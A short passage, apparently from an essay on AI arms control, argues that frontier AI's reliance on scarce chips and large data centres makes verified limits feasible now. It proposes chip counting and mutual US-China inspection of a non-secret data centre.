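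Frontier AI is currently more like the missiles, because it needs expensive equipment that comes from a few factories and sits in large buildings. If training keeps getting cheaper, it will become more like biology. Governments that want the option of a verified limit therefore have a reason to start counting chips and testing inspection methods now. China and the United States could do some of this through their existing dialogue, for example by letting each other's experts inspect one data centre that does no secret work.
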